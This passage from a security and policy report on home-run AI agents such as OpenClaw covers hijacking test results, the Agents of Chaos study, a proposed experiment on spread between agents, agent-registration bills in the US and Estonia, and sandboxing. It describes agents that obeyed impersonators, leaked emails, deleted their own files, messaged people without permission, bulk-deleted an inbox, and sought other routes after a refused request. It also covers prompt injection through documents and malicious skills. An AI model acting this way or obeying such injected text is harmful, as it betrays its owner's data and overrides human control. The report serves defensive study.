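| IronClaw | Rewritten with security as the main aim | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Unlike OpenClaw, IronClaw kept attackers from stealing saved credentials, changing the agent's own program files or reading its standing instructions. It still let them change its settings, tamper with its logs and make it open any web address. It scored well partly because it has fewer features, so four of the attacks did not apply to it. Nanobot did about as well, though security is not its main selling point, so a hobbyist may get as much protection from a simpler agent as from one advertised as secure.

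Two of the attacks succeeded against all four agents. In one, a person allowed to chat with the agent obtained another user's private conversations. In the other, the attacker made the agent message people it had no permission to contact. The second attack matters more for spread, because it could let a hijacked agent send instructions to other people's agents from an account they trust.

Eleven of the 16 attacks came from someone already allowed to message the agent. OpenClaw's developers could object that their documentation tells people who don't trust one another to run separate copies. That defence is reasonable for an assistant with one owner, but much weaker for one on an office Slack account, where an attacker only needs to take over a colleague's login. The other five attacks used a malicious skill, which a sole owner could install by mistake. The tests predate version 2.0, so OpenClaw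 might do better now.

Most of the tests used an open-weight Qwen model. When the researchers repeated them on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most attacks still worked, though some needed adapting. With GPT-5.5, they couldn't steal another user's conversations within their budget. A vendor's model therefore doesn't make up for a weak harness. But the study included no vendor's agent, so it can't show how much worse OpenClaw is than a guarded agent. It also tested each agent alone and didn't measure how compromise spreads between agents.

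### Six agents on shared chat servers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people had more freedom to improvise. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to mislead or break six OpenClaw agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and almost unlimited power to run commands. Four of them used Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on the chat service Discord, while the other two used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another.

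The agents did most of what strangers asked, as long as it didn't look obviously harmful. One gave a researcher who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another refused to reveal a social security number from an email but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. A researcher who changed his display name to the owner's failed to pass as the owner in a channel where the agent had already seen his user ID. In a new private chat, the same agent accepted him as the owner, deleted its memory and settings files, and gave him administrator access.

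One case study comes close to supporting the second premise. A researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for the server and keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher later added new rules to the document, and the agent followed them, removing people from the server and trying to talk other agents into shutting down. The agent also sent the link to another agent unprompted, but the case study doesn't establish that the second agent obeyed the rules.

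Other attempts failed. One agent refused to broadcast a disguised message that would have told other agents to send out information and spread a false alarm. In another case, an agent warned its neighbour that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safer policy. Agents can therefore spread caution to each other as well as compromise.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out what could go wrong, and they give no failure rates. Some attacks worked only after several people had tried. When an OpenClaw agent got stuck during setup, the researchers sometimes used a vendor's coding agent, such as Claude Code, to repair it on the same virtual machine. This put a guarded agent beside an unvetted one, much as on the family computer, but the researchers didn't test whether an attack could spread from one to the other.

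### An experiment with guarded and unvetted agents

No published experiment seems to have put guarded and unvetted agents together and measured how often compromise spreads between them. Research on lasting attacks across groups of agents is scarce. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April and found no standard test for attacks that persist from one session to the next. *Share-Borne AI Virus* has since filled part of this gap, but only for groups where everyone has the same kind of assistant.

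The closest evidence comes from groups that combine different models, and it is mixed. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), models answered difficult questions together while one malicious member tried to mislead them. In a group of Llama models, the honest members abandoned 31% of their correct answers on a mathematics test. Replacing one honest member with a model from another family cut this to 6%. But *Contagion Networks* (2026) found that preferences spread more easily in groups combining GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude than in groups with a single model. Neither study involved hijacked agents or compared a vendor's safeguards with a hobbyist's.

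A direct test could reuse the 30-person groups from *Share-Borne AI Virus*. Some people would have a vendor's agent with its usual settings, and others would have OpenClaw with the settings owners typically leave in place. A few would have an agent on an open-weight model that no longer refuses requests, which could also stand in for a pirated agent. Experimenters would start the same attack in different places and record how often exposure compromised an agent.

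| Attack starts in | Agent exposed to it | What the rate would show |
|---|---|---|
| Unvetted agent | Guarded agent | Whether compromise crosses in the direction the second premise requires |
| Guarded agent | Guarded agent | How much spread would remain if nobody ran unvetted agents |
| Unvetted agent | Unvetted agent | Whether attacks circulate mainly among hobbyists |
| Guarded agent | Unvetted agent | Whether vendors' customers endanger hobbyists |

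The experiment would also need some groups with only guarded agents. Comparing them with mixed groups of the same size would show how many infections the unvetted agents add, including any that pass through several other agents first.

Running the same model in both harnesses would separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts and tool limits. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tuned its attack separately for each model, so its results don't show whether an attack that spreads among DeepSeek assistants would work on a vendor's agent. A fair test would put equal effort into attacking each kind of agent, then check whether one attack can survive in both.

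Permission prompts are harder to simulate because their effect depends on what people click. Volunteers would have to do real tasks with the agents, preferably for long enough to get bored with the prompts. If experimenters assumed that users refuse every strange request, vendors' agents would look safer than they are.

The experiments would also need a fairly large number of exposures. Distinguishing a 10% chance of transmission from a 20% chance takes about 200 exposures of each kind at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. In practice it would take more, because infections within one run aren't independent.

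Vendors would have to cooperate, since their monitoring might otherwise block the accounts halfway through the experiment. The monitoring should stay on, because it's one of the safeguards being tested. The experiment should use fake accounts and have no access to the open internet, given how often agents escaped from tests this year.

The experiments should also include routes other than files. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes how one user can plant content in a company's search index or its store of earlier answers, and so influence the answers everyone else gets from coding tools. A hijacked assistant with its owner's access could presumably do the same.

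An attacker with stolen passwords can bypass the guarded agent, so a simpler test is enough. Experimenters could save dummy login details for a vendor's agent on a shared computer, hijack the unvetted agent, and see whether they can then use those details. The attack would probably work on OpenClaw with its default settings, since Pirch and colleagues stole saved credentials from it. They failed with the other three agents, so the result may depend heavily on which unvetted agent the family has installed.

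## Registering agents and their operators

Nobody knows how many unvetted agents are running or who runs them, and governments have started to propose registers. The United States and Estonia have bills under way. The bills differ in what they would list and in what would happen to someone who doesn't register.

### What a register can list

A register can list the maker of the software, a particular running agent, or the person who operates that agent. Each kind of entry helps answer a different question after something goes wrong, and each is awkward to apply to a program like OpenClaw.

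| Entry | Question it answers | Difficulty with OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Who released this software? | Version 2.0 had 933 contributors, and any owner can change their copy |
| Agent | Which running copy did this? | An owner can start a new copy in minutes and abandon the old one |
| Operator | Who is responsible for it? | If an outsider has taken over the agent, the entry leads to the victim |

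Finding the victim is still useful, because someone can then warn them. A register with email addresses would also give OpenClaw's developers a way to reach owners who haven't installed the latest security fixes. But attackers would have a reason to steal the register, since a list of people who run agents with out-of-date software would save them from having to scan for those agents.

A government can require registration and punish people who ignore the requirement, but it first has to find them, and an assistant behind a home router doesn't show up in internet scans. Alternatively, banks, shops and chat services can turn away unregistered agents. Nobody then has to search for those agents, but this protects only the services that check.

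Academic proposals mostly rely on controlling agents' access to services. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that anyone dealing with it can look up relevant information. A related paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), considers people who run agents without a company in between. It suggests that the businesses they still depend on, such as those that rent out computing power or provide online tools, could apply some of the checks.

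*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate digital records for the user, the agent and the permission, building on the standards behind "sign in with" buttons on websites. The permission record might let an assistant read a calendar for a month and do nothing else. This would help on the family computer even without a public register, because the assistant could use a narrow, temporary permission instead of the owner's password. Proving which software is using the permission is a separate technical problem.

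### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced the bill on July 21. It is mainly a competition bill, and would require large online platforms to let people use an agent of their choice to shop, post or change account settings. For example, an Amazon customer could send her own agent instead of relying on Alexa (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). In return for this access, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency.

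The June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, from Senator Mark Warner's office, covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers. Registration would work as follows:

1. The provider registers before its agent uses the entrance that a platform must maintain for agents. The FTC may accept the provider's own statement that it complies.
2. The FTC, or an independent body it recognises, evaluates the registration within 180 days.
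3. A platform may refuse an agent if the provider hasn't registered, if the agent repeatedly helps with fraud or malicious activity, or if the user has withdrawn consent.
4. A platform may also refuse an agent that fails its security standards, which it must file with the FTC for publication. It has to explain the refusal and give the provider a provisional 14 days to fix the problem, but it can keep the agent out in the meantime. The provider can appeal to the FTC.
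5. The FTC can remove a provider from the register if the provider or its agents break the rules.

The word "may" in the third step matters because the draft forbids an unregistered provider to use the entrance but doesn't oblige the platform to turn its agent away. CyberScoop likewise reported that the FTC could strike off a provider but couldn't stop platforms from dealing with it. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary of the draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a stricter rule that lets in only registered agents. Platforms would probably refuse unregistered agents anyway. They have little commercial reason to welcome outside agents, which is why Warner proposed the bill.

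If the FTC accepts self-attestation, a dishonest provider could apparently register, gain access and operate for up to 180 days before anyone evaluates it. A platform that noticed something wrong could still block the agent on security grounds.

Warner's summary justifies the register with the case of "This Is Your Digital Life", the app that collected Facebook users' data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But a register wouldn't have helped much in that case, because Facebook knew who had made the app. The draft's ban on using people's data for unrelated commercial purposes comes closer to addressing what went wrong.

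This ban is one of several duties that the draft puts on agents. They must protect the user's data, follow the user's directions, avoid foreseeable harm to the user, act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person", and record their actions in real time. They can't pass their authority to another company's agent unless the user has specifically agreed and the other agent is under the same duties. Nobody can waive these duties by contract or consent. The duties give the provider a reason to build an agent that is harder to hijack, although an agent that has been hijacked will ignore them.

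Goodman doubts that the technology is ready, because nobody can yet produce a reliable record of why an agent did something, and when several agents interact it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them. She also points out that the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president fire the heads of independent agencies, so a register at the FTC would be more exposed to politics than the draft seems to assume. That exposure looks more dangerous for a project such as OpenClaw, which could lose access for all its users at once, than for a single hobbyist unknown to politicians.

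According to the U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), Warner introduced the bill without cosponsors, and it went to the commerce committee. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Another bill in the same package may matter more for pirated agents. Senator Mark Warner's office says in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) that the SAFE AI Act would prohibit software designed to get around AI safety controls. The bill mainly concerns sexual images made with AI, but a ban worded this way might also cover people who distribute "unlocked" agents, and it would not require a register.

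### Running your own agent under the draft

The June draft counts a person who operates an agent solely on their own behalf as a provider. The owner of the family's assistant would therefore have to register with the FTC before the assistant used a large platform's entrance for agents. If the assistant also handled a spouse's account, the owner would be a provider for the spouse as well.

Many of the duties make little sense for a person who is both provider and user. The owner would have to keep records for themselves and make sure their agent didn't act against their own interests. Because nobody can waive the duties, an owner couldn't lawfully choose to risk their own data on a large platform. Enforcement against an owner seems unlikely, and the draft counts violations by the number of users affected, which would be one in this case.

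The introduced bill may have been written less with hobbyists in mind. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says it assumes that consumers will get their agents from other providers, and that it doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser and visit the platform as the user. OpenClaw can browse the web, so a hobbyist who found registration tedious could skip it and send the agent through the ordinary website. The platform might detect and block the agent, but it would then be in the same contest over disguised bots that websites face today.

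The FTC would also have to handle a large number of registrations. If only one in a hundred of OpenClaw's reported 3 million monthly users registered at the same time, the agency and its certifiers would have to evaluate about 170 registrations a day to finish within 180 days. At its pace before version 2.0, OpenClaw would issue about 80 releases in that time, so one evaluation would be little evidence of an agent's safety six months later. Self-attestation would keep the queue short, but an agent is still unvetted if only its operator has vouched that its settings are safe.

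It is also unclear whether OpenClaw's foundation would have to register. The draft covers anyone who "operates or offers" an agent, and the foundation offers one to the public. If the foundation counts as a provider, a pattern of violations by its agents could get it removed from the register, even though it can't see or control its users' installations. If it doesn't, each owner is responsible for code that hundreds of other people wrote.

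Neither reading settles who pays when an agent causes a loss. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't divide losses between consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent with valid credentials does something its user never authorized. A hijacked assistant would usually be such a case, because its registration would be genuine and the platform would have been right to admit it, but its instructions would have come from an attacker's email.

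### Estonia's agent code

Estonia already gives its residents digital identities, which they use to sign documents and deal with the state. In June 2026 its prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan to extend the system to agents acting for people and organisations. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) explains that an owner could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment, or acting within a spending limit. The aim was to stop people from giving an assistant access to everything they have.

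Such limits would have addressed one of the main weaknesses of home-run agents. An attacker who hijacks an assistant that can only view a tax return can still steal the information in it, but can't file a false return. The limits would hold even if the attacker controlled the model completely, as long as the government's systems enforced them and the assistant couldn't find its owner's full login on the same computer.

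By October the plan was much smaller. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), each individual could register one agent at first, and companies would have to wait. A shared register would link the agent's code to the person, so that authorities could check whom it was acting for. Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, said the codes would only help people distinguish themselves from software acting in their name. She said they wouldn't give agents identities of their own, although the June announcement had promised "digital identities for AI agents".

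Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of comments. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. No ministry had approved it by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that did.

Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, argued that registration alone doesn't make an agent secure. The agent would also need to prove its identity and sign documents about as securely as a person can with an Estonian ID card. He warned that overall security could fall if the agent's method is weaker and its owner gives it broad authority. By the weakest-link rule, someone with a strong ID card and a weakly protected agent, both able to make payments, is only as safe as the agent. An official code might even encourage people to give their agents more authority.

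The cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on November 12. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that it would amend the Public Information Act and let people register a code, though Teige thinks the harder question is who authorized a given action. The bill is intended partly to guarantee that agents' actions are safe and controllable, according to the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости in *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). A code could show that an agent made a request for a particular person, but it can't guarantee safety or control, because an agent obeying instructions hidden in a web page would present the same code as one obeying its owner.

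As described, Estonia's register is voluntary, and unregistered agents are not blocked. At first, it would mainly let honest owners label their agents. Government services could later refuse agents without a code, which would give the register more force. But the limit of one agent per owner would be awkward for hobbyists, who may well run several.

### Lessons from drones

The United States already requires hobbyists to register with the government if they fly drones weighing more than 250 grams. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced registration in December 2015. A court struck down the requirement for hobbyists in May 2017, and Congress restored it that December. A hobbyist registers once and puts the same number on every drone they own, while a commercial operator registers each drone separately.

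By late 2024 the FAA had roughly 800,000 drone registrations, about half of them from hobbyists. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people fly without registering. A register of AI agents would have the same problem, but it would give the first reasonable minimum for the number of agents run at home, which would help researchers estimate how often attackers take them over. Careful owners are more likely to register, though, so the registered agents would probably be safer than the rest.

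The weight limit also affected what companies sold. In 2019 DJI, the largest drone maker, released a 249-gram model that hobbyists could fly without registering. Exempting small agents would be sensible in principle, but software has no equivalent of weight, since a tiny program with a bank password can do more harm than a large one without it.

Since March 2024 the FAA has also enforced Remote ID, which requires most registered drones to broadcast an identifying number, their position and the position of the operator or take-off point. Anyone nearby can receive the signal, but only the authorities can match a registration number to a name. This is a reasonable compromise on privacy, and a similar system could work for agents. But collecting identities is not enough on its own. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2024 that local police knew little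 about Remote ID and needed more help from the FAA to use it.

Remote ID relies heavily on manufacturers, who build the transmitter into new drones. OpenClaw's developers could build in an ID too, but the software's licence lets anyone remove it. People can also see an unidentified drone overhead, whereas an agent using its owner's browser may look just like its owner to a website.

### Lessons from Android

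Google's verification of Android developers is closer to the problem, because it registers people who publish software. In August 2025, Google announced that certain Android phones would install only apps whose developers had proved their identity. The rule would cover apps from outside Google's store. It would start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and extend to other countries from 2027. Google compared it to an airport ID check, which confirms a traveller's identity without searching their bags.

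Google's main evidence was that it had found more than 50 times as much malware from apps downloaded from the internet as from apps in its store. The figure supports the view that unofficial sources are dangerous, but it doesn't show how much verification would help, because Google also scans the apps in its store and removes bad ones. If scanning accounts for most of the gap, identifying developers elsewhere would reduce malware far less than the ratio suggests. Google also benefits from making other sources less convenient.

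The strongest argument for verification is that it makes repeat offences harder, because a developer who loses an account can't simply open another under a new name. ClawHavoc suggests that this could work for skills, since only 12 accounts had uploaded all the malicious packages that Antiy counted. Verifying the people who publish skills would also be much less work than verifying the millions who run agents.

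Determined attackers could still buy or steal identities, or take over an honest publisher's account, as the intruder in the Cline case did with a stolen token. Whoever attacked xz under the name "Jia Tan" might have been deterred by an identity check, or might have produced convincing identity documents.

F-Droid, a catalogue of free open-source apps, objected that Google's rule could end the project, because F-Droid can't force its volunteer developers to register with Google. Other critics disliked giving one company a say over all the software on people's phones, and worried about developers who need to stay anonymous, such as those who write apps for dissidents. Google made concessions in November 2025, promising a lighter account for students and hobbyists who share apps with a few devices, and a way for experienced users to install unverified apps after several warnings.

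These concessions seem right for hobbyists, but they leave room for deception. People who followed ClawHavoc's fake installation steps might also click through warnings if the instructions told them to. On Macs, the attackers' script had already bypassed a similar safeguard by removing the marker that prompts Apple's system to check whether a program comes from a known developer.

### Who stays outside the gate

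People with pirated agents won't volunteer to register them, but services can partly solve this by requiring registration. If a bank accepts only registered agents, someone with an "unlocked" copy has to lie on the form, disguise the agent as a person or give up using it there. Some will lie, particularly where the register doesn't verify what they enter. But a false entry gives investigators a lead, and a service can block one registered agent without banning every customer who shares its internet address.

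A gate can also limit the harm when an attacker makes a hobbyist agent message people it shouldn't, an attack that worked on all four agents Pirch and colleagues tested. If WhatsApp labelled messages from registered agents, someone who got a strange request from a cousin's account would know that the cousin might not have written it. This works only if owners register their agents. A burdensome register could push hobbyists to disguise their agents, leaving services less able to tell agents from people than before.

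Registration does not protect the shared laptop. An unregistered assistant can still read the coding agent's saved keys and plant instructions in its files, because neither action passes through an online service. In the earlier worked example, registering the unvetted agent changes neither its chance of compromise nor the chance that the compromise spreads. The guarded agent's risk would fall only if registration led the owner to do something else, such as install updates more promptly. An attacker who has stolen a password can also log in as the owner and avoid the checks on agents.

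The burden would fall mostly on people who obey the rules. One short form is a minor nuisance for hobbyists, but real-time records, a legal standard of care and repeated evaluations might make them stop running their own agents. Some would then move to a vendor's agent, which may well be safer for the household. Others would keep using the same program without registering it. Home-built agents also give vendors some competition, which Warner's bill is partly meant to encourage.

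Loss of privacy is a more serious drawback. A central register would show who uses agents, and perhaps for what. An agent's activity log would contain purchases, messages and account changes, and on a home computer it might be kept in a plain file beside the user's passwords, where a thief could take both. A register that held only a number and a contact address, with names available by court order, would lose little of the security benefit.

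Any register of individual agents needs an exemption for research. A study like *Share-Borne AI Virus* creates thousands of assistants that exist only for the experiment. Registering each one would be pointless because none uses a real account. The laboratory would need only a single entry, and only if its agents used outside services.

On balance, registering the people who publish skills and other add-ons looks worthwhile, provided trusted groups can vouch for anonymous authors. Narrow permissions like those in Estonia's original plan also look worthwhile, but a service enforces them, so they would work without a public list. The case for making every hobbyist register is weak, because registration would demand the most from harmless owners and wouldn't affect how a compromise could reach a guarded agent on the same machine.

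### The four test cases

Registration would have made little difference to the hijacked Cline release, because a known developer's genuine token authorized it and the copy of OpenClaw it installed never tried to use an online service. Registration might have stopped the booby-trapped "unlocked" Claude Code if the victim's computer refused programs from unidentified makers, though some victims would have overridden the warning. A register of agents would have been irrelevant in that case, because the program was malware posing as an agent. The malicious skills of ClawHavoc are the best case for registration, because identity checks on publishers would have forced the attackers to use a dozen convincing identities instead of a dozen week-old accounts, and would have made it harder for them to return after a ban. OpenAI's agents had a well-known maker and operator, but they broke into Hugging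 Face using exposed keys and software flaws, which an agent can do without showing its registration.

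## Sandboxes and separate devices

Even a registered assistant on the family computer can open the coding agent's saved keys. Isolation removes that access. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, isolation also lowered the guarded agent's risk more than any other change, provided the owner could cut the chance of transmission tenfold. Whether a tenfold cut is realistic depends on which barrier the owner chooses and how many exceptions they allow to keep the assistant useful.

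### Permission prompts

A permission prompt is the weakest barrier, because the agent keeps all its powers and the prompt blocks only what a person refuses. It needs no setup, but it takes up the owner's attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) explains that some users switch prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. Of the 290 reports the paper draws on, 105 involved problems with how users reviewed the agent's actions. In 80 the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for anyone to judge the request (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

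The best figures on how often users approve an agent's requests come from a vendor's product, Claude Code. Its users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the percentage doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A plan gives people more to disagree with, though the gap also suggests that they read a request more closely when they can understand it.

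Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did so after 50 or more prompts. A separate AI model that automatically reviewed the same commands blocked 89% of them. The testers caught only six that it missed, so asking a person as well would have stopped very few more.

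The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so owners may be more careful at home. Anthropic was also defending a product change, since the automatic reviewer replaced prompts as the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August. The drop from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because it fits older research, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), that found people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them. According to the same paper, experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so someone who no longer reads prompts may still be watching the agent.

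Even refusing a request may not stop an agent, because agents look for another way to finish the job. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, saw the agent try a different approach, and couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so the vendor's permission prompts protect fewer people than the product's design suggests. There seem to be no comparable figures for OpenClaw.

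### Barriers on the same computer

A stronger protection is a limit that the operating system enforces whatever the owner clicks. The simplest is a separate user account for the assistant, which lets the system block it from opening the coding agent's keys in the family's main account. This works only if the permissions on those files are tight, and on some computers one account can read much of another's home folder until someone changes the settings. A separate account uses almost no memory and costs almost nothing, but the owner has to pass files to the assistant through a shared folder. It also doesn't restrict the assistant's internet connection or online accounts, and an attacker who gains administrator rights can get around it.

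A container goes further by giving a program its own files and network connection. The program still shares the core of the operating system, the kernel, with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel may let an attacker out. OpenClaw's optional sandbox uses a container by default. Commands inside it have no network access, can't change system files and run without administrator rights, according to OpenClaw's documentation. The owner can share extra folders with the container, but a fixed list blocks those that hold credentials or system files.

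But OpenClaw's container holds only the tools. The gateway, which has the chat connections and credentials, stays outside. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, a documentation page from before version 2.0, also describes a setting that sandboxes group chats but leaves the owner's main chat running on the real machine. If the owner uses the main chat to ask about a poisoned email, the sandbox doesn't help. NemoClaw avoids this problem by putting the whole agent in the sandbox. In the tests by Pirch and colleagues, all five attacks on the host system and the agent's core files worked against OpenClaw without its sandbox, but only one worked against NemoClaw.

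The drawback of a container is mostly inconvenience. With no network, the assistant can't install packages. OpenClaw's standard container also lacks Node, a program that some skills need, and doesn't receive the keys saved on the host, so the owner has to supply any that a skill requires. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new ability needs configuring and anything that needs network or host access breaks the isolation. An owner who makes an exception for each new skill could end up with a container that blocks very little.

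A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system and kernel. An attacker who controls everything inside it still needs a flaw in the software that runs it to reach the real computer. Such flaws are harder to find and exploit than mistakes in an ordinary program's settings. The main openings are ones the owner creates for convenience, such as a shared folder or clipboard. The virtual machine can usually also reach other devices on the home network. It uses several gigabytes of memory and disk space, and the owner has to update a second operating system.

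### A separate device

Moving the assistant to a separate device, such as a spare laptop, also stops it from sharing hardware with the family computer. It then can't read anything saved on that computer unless it gets in over the network. However, the owner has to buy, power and update another machine, and may not be nearby when something goes wrong.

Running an agent on a separate device doesn't protect the online accounts it can access. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts how an OpenClaw installation began bulk-deleting the inbox of Meta's director of AI safety, who couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the Mac mini hosting it. The article doesn't mention an attacker. The agent had permission to manage the email, so it could delete messages regardless of where it ran.

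### Narrow accounts and short address lists

Accounts with limited access reduce this kind of damage whichever barrier the owner uses. The assistant could have its own email address, to which the owner forwards only certain messages, instead of the owner's email password. It could also have its own key for the AI model, with a spending cap, and permission to read the family calendar but not change it. For an agent shared by a company team, OpenClaw's documentation similarly recommends a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container with its own user account and browser profile, and warns against signing in to personal Apple or Google accounts or a personal password manager.

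Email needs particular care because many services use it to send password-reset links. Even inside a virtual machine, an assistant that can read the owner's whole inbox may be able to take over accounts whose passwords it never had, including the one used for the coding agent.

Version 2.0 of OpenClaw applies the same idea to coding work on rented machines. The rented machine has no lasting access to the owner's GitHub or model accounts. It receives credentials that expire after ten minutes, so a thief would have little time to use them.

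The second measure is a list of permitted network addresses. NemoClaw comes with one. When the agent tries an address that isn't on the list, the software intercepts the request and lets the owner decide whether to allow it. A list like this would have cut off the attacker's server in *Share-Borne AI Virus* and left only the weaker version of that attack.

But the list has to include the services the assistant uses, and attackers can use those services too. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), the permitted destinations include GitHub, npm, ClawHub and Telegram. The ClawHavoc attackers published their skills on ClawHub and kept their Windows program on GitHub. A hijacked agent could also post stolen files to a GitHub page or send them over Telegram. A shorter list is safer, but each address the owner leaves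 out may trigger another prompt and lead to the same approval fatigue.

### The family computer with a virtual machine

Suppose the family moves its assistant into a virtual machine but leaves the coding agent where it was. The assistant gets its own email address, WhatsApp number and model key. It has no shared folder and no saved passwords belonging to anyone else.

| Path to the coding agent or its user | Before | After the move |
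|---|---|---|
| Saved passwords and keys | Open | Closed, unless the attacker escapes from the virtual machine |
| Project files the coding agent reads | Open | Closed, but a shared folder would reopen it |
| The account with the AI vendor | Open if both agents use it | Closed, because the assistant has its own |
| A malicious program that the assistant installs | Runs on the family computer | Stays in the virtual machine |
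| Other devices on the home network | Open | Open, unless the owner blocks them |
| Documents a person carries across | Open | Open |
| Chat messages and email | Open | Open, though they no longer come from the owner's own account |

The paths to harm that a sandbox or separate device closes are mostly those that need nobody's cooperation, such as password theft. On most of the remaining paths, the coding agent has to read something or a person has to believe something, so the vendor's safeguards or the family's common sense may prevent the harm.

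Documents are probably the most important remaining path. If the assistant drafts a specification for a school project and someone saves it in the coding folder, any hidden instruction goes with it. The family would be safer treating such a file like an attachment from a stranger, but people are unlikely to keep this up with a program they use every day.

In the earlier example, the compromise had a 50% chance of spreading. Suppose this came from a 45% chance through local paths, such as saved passwords, and an independent 10% chance through documents and chat. Closing the local paths would cut the chance of spreading to 10% and the guarded agent's yearly risk from about 16% to 4%. This is a large improvement, though a tenfold cut in transmission would reduce the risk further. These numbers, like the original ones, are invented.

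The closest measurement of the document path is a test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs hid 72 attacks in material that coding agents read or browsed, and tried each attack ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models running in Claude Code with its automatic reviewer. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex with a similar reviewer, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, an agent that read ten infected documents would have about a 45% chance of being compromised by at least one.

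The zero result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Claude Code is immune. The attacks came from work on an older Claude model, and an attacker who tuned them to newer models might do better. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results. Still, the test suggests that the danger that remains after isolation depends heavily on which guarded agent reads the documents.

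The virtual machine doesn't make the assistant harder to hijack. An attacker could still read the forwarded school emails and send messages to the family's friends from the assistant's number. But the owner would lose less and could replace the assistant more easily, by deleting the virtual machine and starting again from a clean copy.

### What OpenClaw 2.0 switches on

Any OpenClaw owner who knows about this protection can use most of it. But TechSpot noted that version 2.0, released in August 2026, still left sandboxing off by default. The table combines the project's documentation with press accounts of the release.

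| Protection | Default in version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| The gateway accepts connections only from the same computer | On |
| Setup stops if a network installation would have no authentication | On |
| OpenClaw removes recognised secrets from logs and transcripts | On, and the owner can't switch it off |
| Commands run in a sandbox | Off |
| The owner approves commands before they run | Off |
| Extra checks on program code typed directly into a command | Off |
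| A password manager, 1Password, hands out credentials | Optional |

The first two protections keep strangers from connecting to the agent over a network. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports the change to network setup. That change should reduce the number of unprotected agents that internet scans find. The two protections listed after log redaction in the table would limit an attacker who gets in through an email or a skill, but the owner has to turn them on. The defaults therefore do more to prevent exposed gateways than to limit attacks like ClawHavoc.

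Approvals have improved for owners who use them. "Always allow" now covers only the same command, with the same details, in the folder where the owner approved it. On a Mac, OpenClaw keeps its approval windows out of the agent's screenshots and blocks its built-in mouse and keyboard control while a request is waiting, which makes it harder for the agent to approve its own request. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* says this protection doesn't cover every tool that can control the screen, and that approvals reduce the risk of accidents but don't separate one user from another.

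According to the same page, OpenClaw can also run Claude Code for its owner, and OpenClaw's policy then decides Claude Code's permission requests. If that policy is never to ask, the vendor's prompts give the owner little protection, even though the vendor's own program is doing the work.

Tightening the settings is fairly easy. One command applies a "cautious" policy that runs only listed commands and asks about the rest, and another checks the installation for weak settings. But an owner has to know that these commands exist. Pirch and colleagues used recommended defaults in most of their tests because they expected typical users to use them, and they argue that security shouldn't depend on expertise. The makers of Nanobot, another agent in those tests, leave its sandbox off because the sandbox works only on Linux and they want the program to run on Windows and Macs too.

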